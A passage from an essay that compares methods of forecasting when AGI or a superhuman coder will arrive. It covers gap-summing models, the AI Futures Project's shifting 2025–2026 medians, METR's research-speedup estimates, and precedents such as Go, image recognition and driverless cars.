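He would also stretch the distribution to allow for changes in the number of people doing original research. If insights came twice as fast, people would make twenty years' progress in ten. In the example, the chance of finding four insights within ten years would rise from 4% to 24%, and the average of the two cases from 38% to 58%. But he doubts that twice as many researchers would have twice as many insights, because many newcomers work on the same things and some ideas have to wait for others.

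A forecaster can even estimate dates without a list of hurdles. Open Philanthropy published a forecast that ignored the achievements of AI research and relied on comparisons with similar cases in history. It gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1–18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Its author warned that the method left out some of the evidence. The gap between this 8% and the example's 38% comes mostly from different assumptions about the rate of discovery, and admitting ignorance about the hurdles doesn't settle which rate is right.

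### Adding up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote a more detailed forecast, *Timelines Forecast*, to accompany the scenario *AI 2027*. They tried to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, which is a much narrower target than AGI. The coder had to do any coding the best engineer at a leading AI company could do, do it 30 times as fast, and be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

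They started with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a program can score, such as making a piece of training code run faster. By extending the trend in scores, they expected AI to match the best people on it in 2026. They then listed what such an AI still couldn't do and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, closing each gap would take. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

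| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Gaps nobody has thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

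Each gap includes the ones before it, so an AI has to cross them in order. The figures are medians, and the ranges around them are wide. For example, Lifland thought that learning to work without tests could take anywhere from 0.8 to 45 months. The simulation also assumed that improving AI would speed up the research, so the total in calendar months would be smaller than the sum of a column.

Connections between hurdles cause less error when adding up times than when multiplying chances. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that if one gap turned out to be hard, the others probably would too. This makes very short and very long totals more likely but doesn't change the average. Multiplying five chances of 60% gives 7.8%, but the same kind of connection can raise the chance of clearing all five to 60%.

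In April 2025 this method gave a median of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same forecast for RE-Bench, so the four-year difference between their medians came from their forecasts of what would happen afterwards. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* points out that some of the other evidence may also be too encouraging, because METR's coding tasks compare AI with competent people, while a superhuman coder has to beat the best engineer at a leading company.

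The last row of the table is the hardest to defend. Lifland allowed only five and a half months for it, but it should perhaps be the largest if Yudkowsky is right that people can't list what is missing until they have nearly finished. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that such forecasts have a bad record because people keep finding new gaps after crossing the old ones. A reply in the same discussion accepts that people were wrong about chess, but says that with earlier benchmarks it was usually more obvious that solving them would leave a long way to go.

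Both have a point. RE-Bench is much closer to the work of an AI engineer than chess is to intelligence in general. But a gap is on the list because nobody has a good test for it. Once somebody writes a good test, companies train their models to pass it, and people find out what it doesn't measure.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The list of gaps persuaded at least one expert. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's argument, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). AI Futures Project is the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Its record of past forecasts shows how far two careful people can move:

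| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Very little of the movement in forecast dates since April 2025 came from adding or removing hurdles. In May 2025 Lifland corrected the model that added up the gaps, without changing the gaps themselves, and its median date for a superhuman coder moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest correction accounted for software improvements getting harder to find.

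In December 2025 the group replaced the whole model, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. The new model extrapolated the length of coding tasks AI could manage instead of adding up gaps. It predicted a superhuman coder three to five years later than the old one had. Most of the difference came from better modelling, especially of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Part of that improvement came from fixing a bug in the old model.

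By then, Kokotajlo thought continual learning and learning from less data were the two most plausible limits on current methods, but he wasn't sure that AI needed either to automate most AI research. If it doesn't, AI could remove those limits itself, as Demski argued, and a correct list of the obstacles to AGI may be little help in predicting when it will arrive.

The dates then began to move earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

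By August the group preferred a method with no list of gaps. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, asked how much faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled their speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean twenty times the speed. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the original speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

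The date depends heavily on the starting estimate of how much AI speeds up work. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees thought that AI made them about four times as fast, while a METR study had found a speedup of 4% to 20%. The same calculation gives September 2027 with the employees' figure and May 2029 with a speedup of 20%. After also weighing other methods, Kokotajlo settled on November 2027, Halstead on January 2029 and Lifland on January 2030.

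Three months later they changed their minds again. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's progress, with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's internal models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. The public version of its report left out the evidence that more computing power couldn't explain the speedup.

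Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now all thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

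This was especially awkward for Lifland. In December 2025 he was glad he had chosen 2030 for a superhuman coder instead of trusting the first model's early date. Eleven months later, the early date looked better. The model's results had also surprised the group in both directions within a year, so the latest forecast could easily move again.

In his 2025 comments, Benson-Tilsen had given a reason to doubt such forecasts, using an example about bottlenecks. To apply it roughly to research, suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent on coding. If AI cuts the coding to one day, the project takes 51 days and research goes about twice as fast. Making the coding another ten times faster would save less than a day. For research to keep speeding up, AI has to get better at everything else too, including having new ideas.

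In this example, we'd expect a speedup of 1.7 from AI that does nearly all the coding and nothing else, whether or not it is about to take over the rest of the research. If research were soon going three or four times as fast, coding alone couldn't explain it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions some evidence about the other parts of the work. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. But the tasks had answers a computer could check, and AI tends to do best on tasks like that.

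Other people also brought their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Nobody had announced a solution to continual learning, which Patel had seen as the main obstacle, but the evidence about how fast AI research was going had changed. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

### Two cases, both successes

People who cite image recognition and Go as evidence about AGI are using a sample of two, and they know about both because researchers succeeded at them. If researchers reached only half of their ambitious goals, two goals picked at random would both be successes a quarter of the time. But if goals are picked because they were successes, both will be successes even if researchers failed at nearly everything else.

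People who argue that engineers get past obstacles tend to leave out abandoned goals, such as the Hyperloop, a plan for trains in vacuum tubes. In 2013 Allyn-Feuer wrote that three parts of the design wouldn't work, including floating the trains on a cushion of air. The companies later gave up all three, and development has largely stopped. Allyn-Feuer chose this example from his successful predictions, and he admits that some of his others failed.

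The two AI successes also don't suggest any particular delay between naming a hurdle and reaching the milestone. Selfridge and Neisser named theirs 52 years before AlexNet, Geman and colleagues 20 years before it, and Pinto and colleagues only four. In Go, Müller named his 14 years before the match with Lee Sedol, and Couëtoux and colleagues named theirs about two years before it. All of them had identified something important. Somebody who reads a good list of hurdles today can't tell whether the milestone is decades away, as it was in 1960, or a few years away, as it was in 2013.

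Image recognition and Go were also narrow tasks, each with a score, and a program could succeed at one without being able to do anything else. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, noted the common view that separate areas of AI were advancing quickly but systems that combined them were not. If one program understands speech and another recognises faces, a company still can't replace a receptionist, who has to do both at once and use one to help with the other.

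That was a good objection in 2015, but it is weaker now. The same model can read a contract, describe a photograph and write a program, without anyone having to connect three separate systems by hand. AGI still covers far more tasks than image recognition or Go did, so there are more chances for one of them to cause trouble.

Brundage also reported that short-term technology forecasts had generally done better than long-term ones, and that forecasts with numbers had done better than those without. This suggests using a list of hurdles mainly to predict the next few things AI will learn to do. A forecaster could check those predictions after a year or two before using the list to predict AGI.

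### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a third case, in which the hurdle was named but took longer to overcome than the industry expected. In 2016 several large car companies said that by 2021 they would have cars that could drive themselves within a limited area. Allyn-Feuer wrote that they wouldn't, because of the many rare situations that come up on the road. He counts this as a correct prediction, and it mostly was, although Waymo opened a small driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

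He was right about the hurdle and roughly right about the delay. But "the long tail" is a name for hundreds of problems, and as Newman argued, engineers had to discover many of them on the road. An outsider could at least have tracked progress by how many miles a car drove before a person had to take over.

Driverless cars look like a close precedent for a forecast that starts with a benchmark and adds up gaps. Several cars met the benchmark in 2007 by finishing a race through mock city streets. A sensible forecaster could then have listed the well-known gaps, such as heavy rain, cyclists and roadworks, and allowed a few months for anything else. Waymo's small service near Phoenix came 13 years after the race, and expansion to several cities took longer. Much of that time went on situations that would have been in the last row of the table.

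We can't work out from one case how many months Lifland should have allowed for unknown gaps. Rare situations also held up cars more than image recognition or Go because cars had to be much more reliable. AlexNet won easily even though it got 15% of its photographs wrong, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol despite losing one of their five games. A taxi that made a serious mistake on one journey in a thousand would kill people every week in a large city.

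AI research is closer to the photograph contest in this respect. Researchers expect most experiments to fail, and if an AI writes a bad program, a test will often catch it before it does harm. A few unsolved gaps might therefore do little to delay the arrival of an AI that can do this research. But the full range of human intellectual work also includes prescribing drugs to children and deciding whether a bridge is safe to reopen. Learning to handle the rare cases in that work could take years, as it did for self-driving cars.
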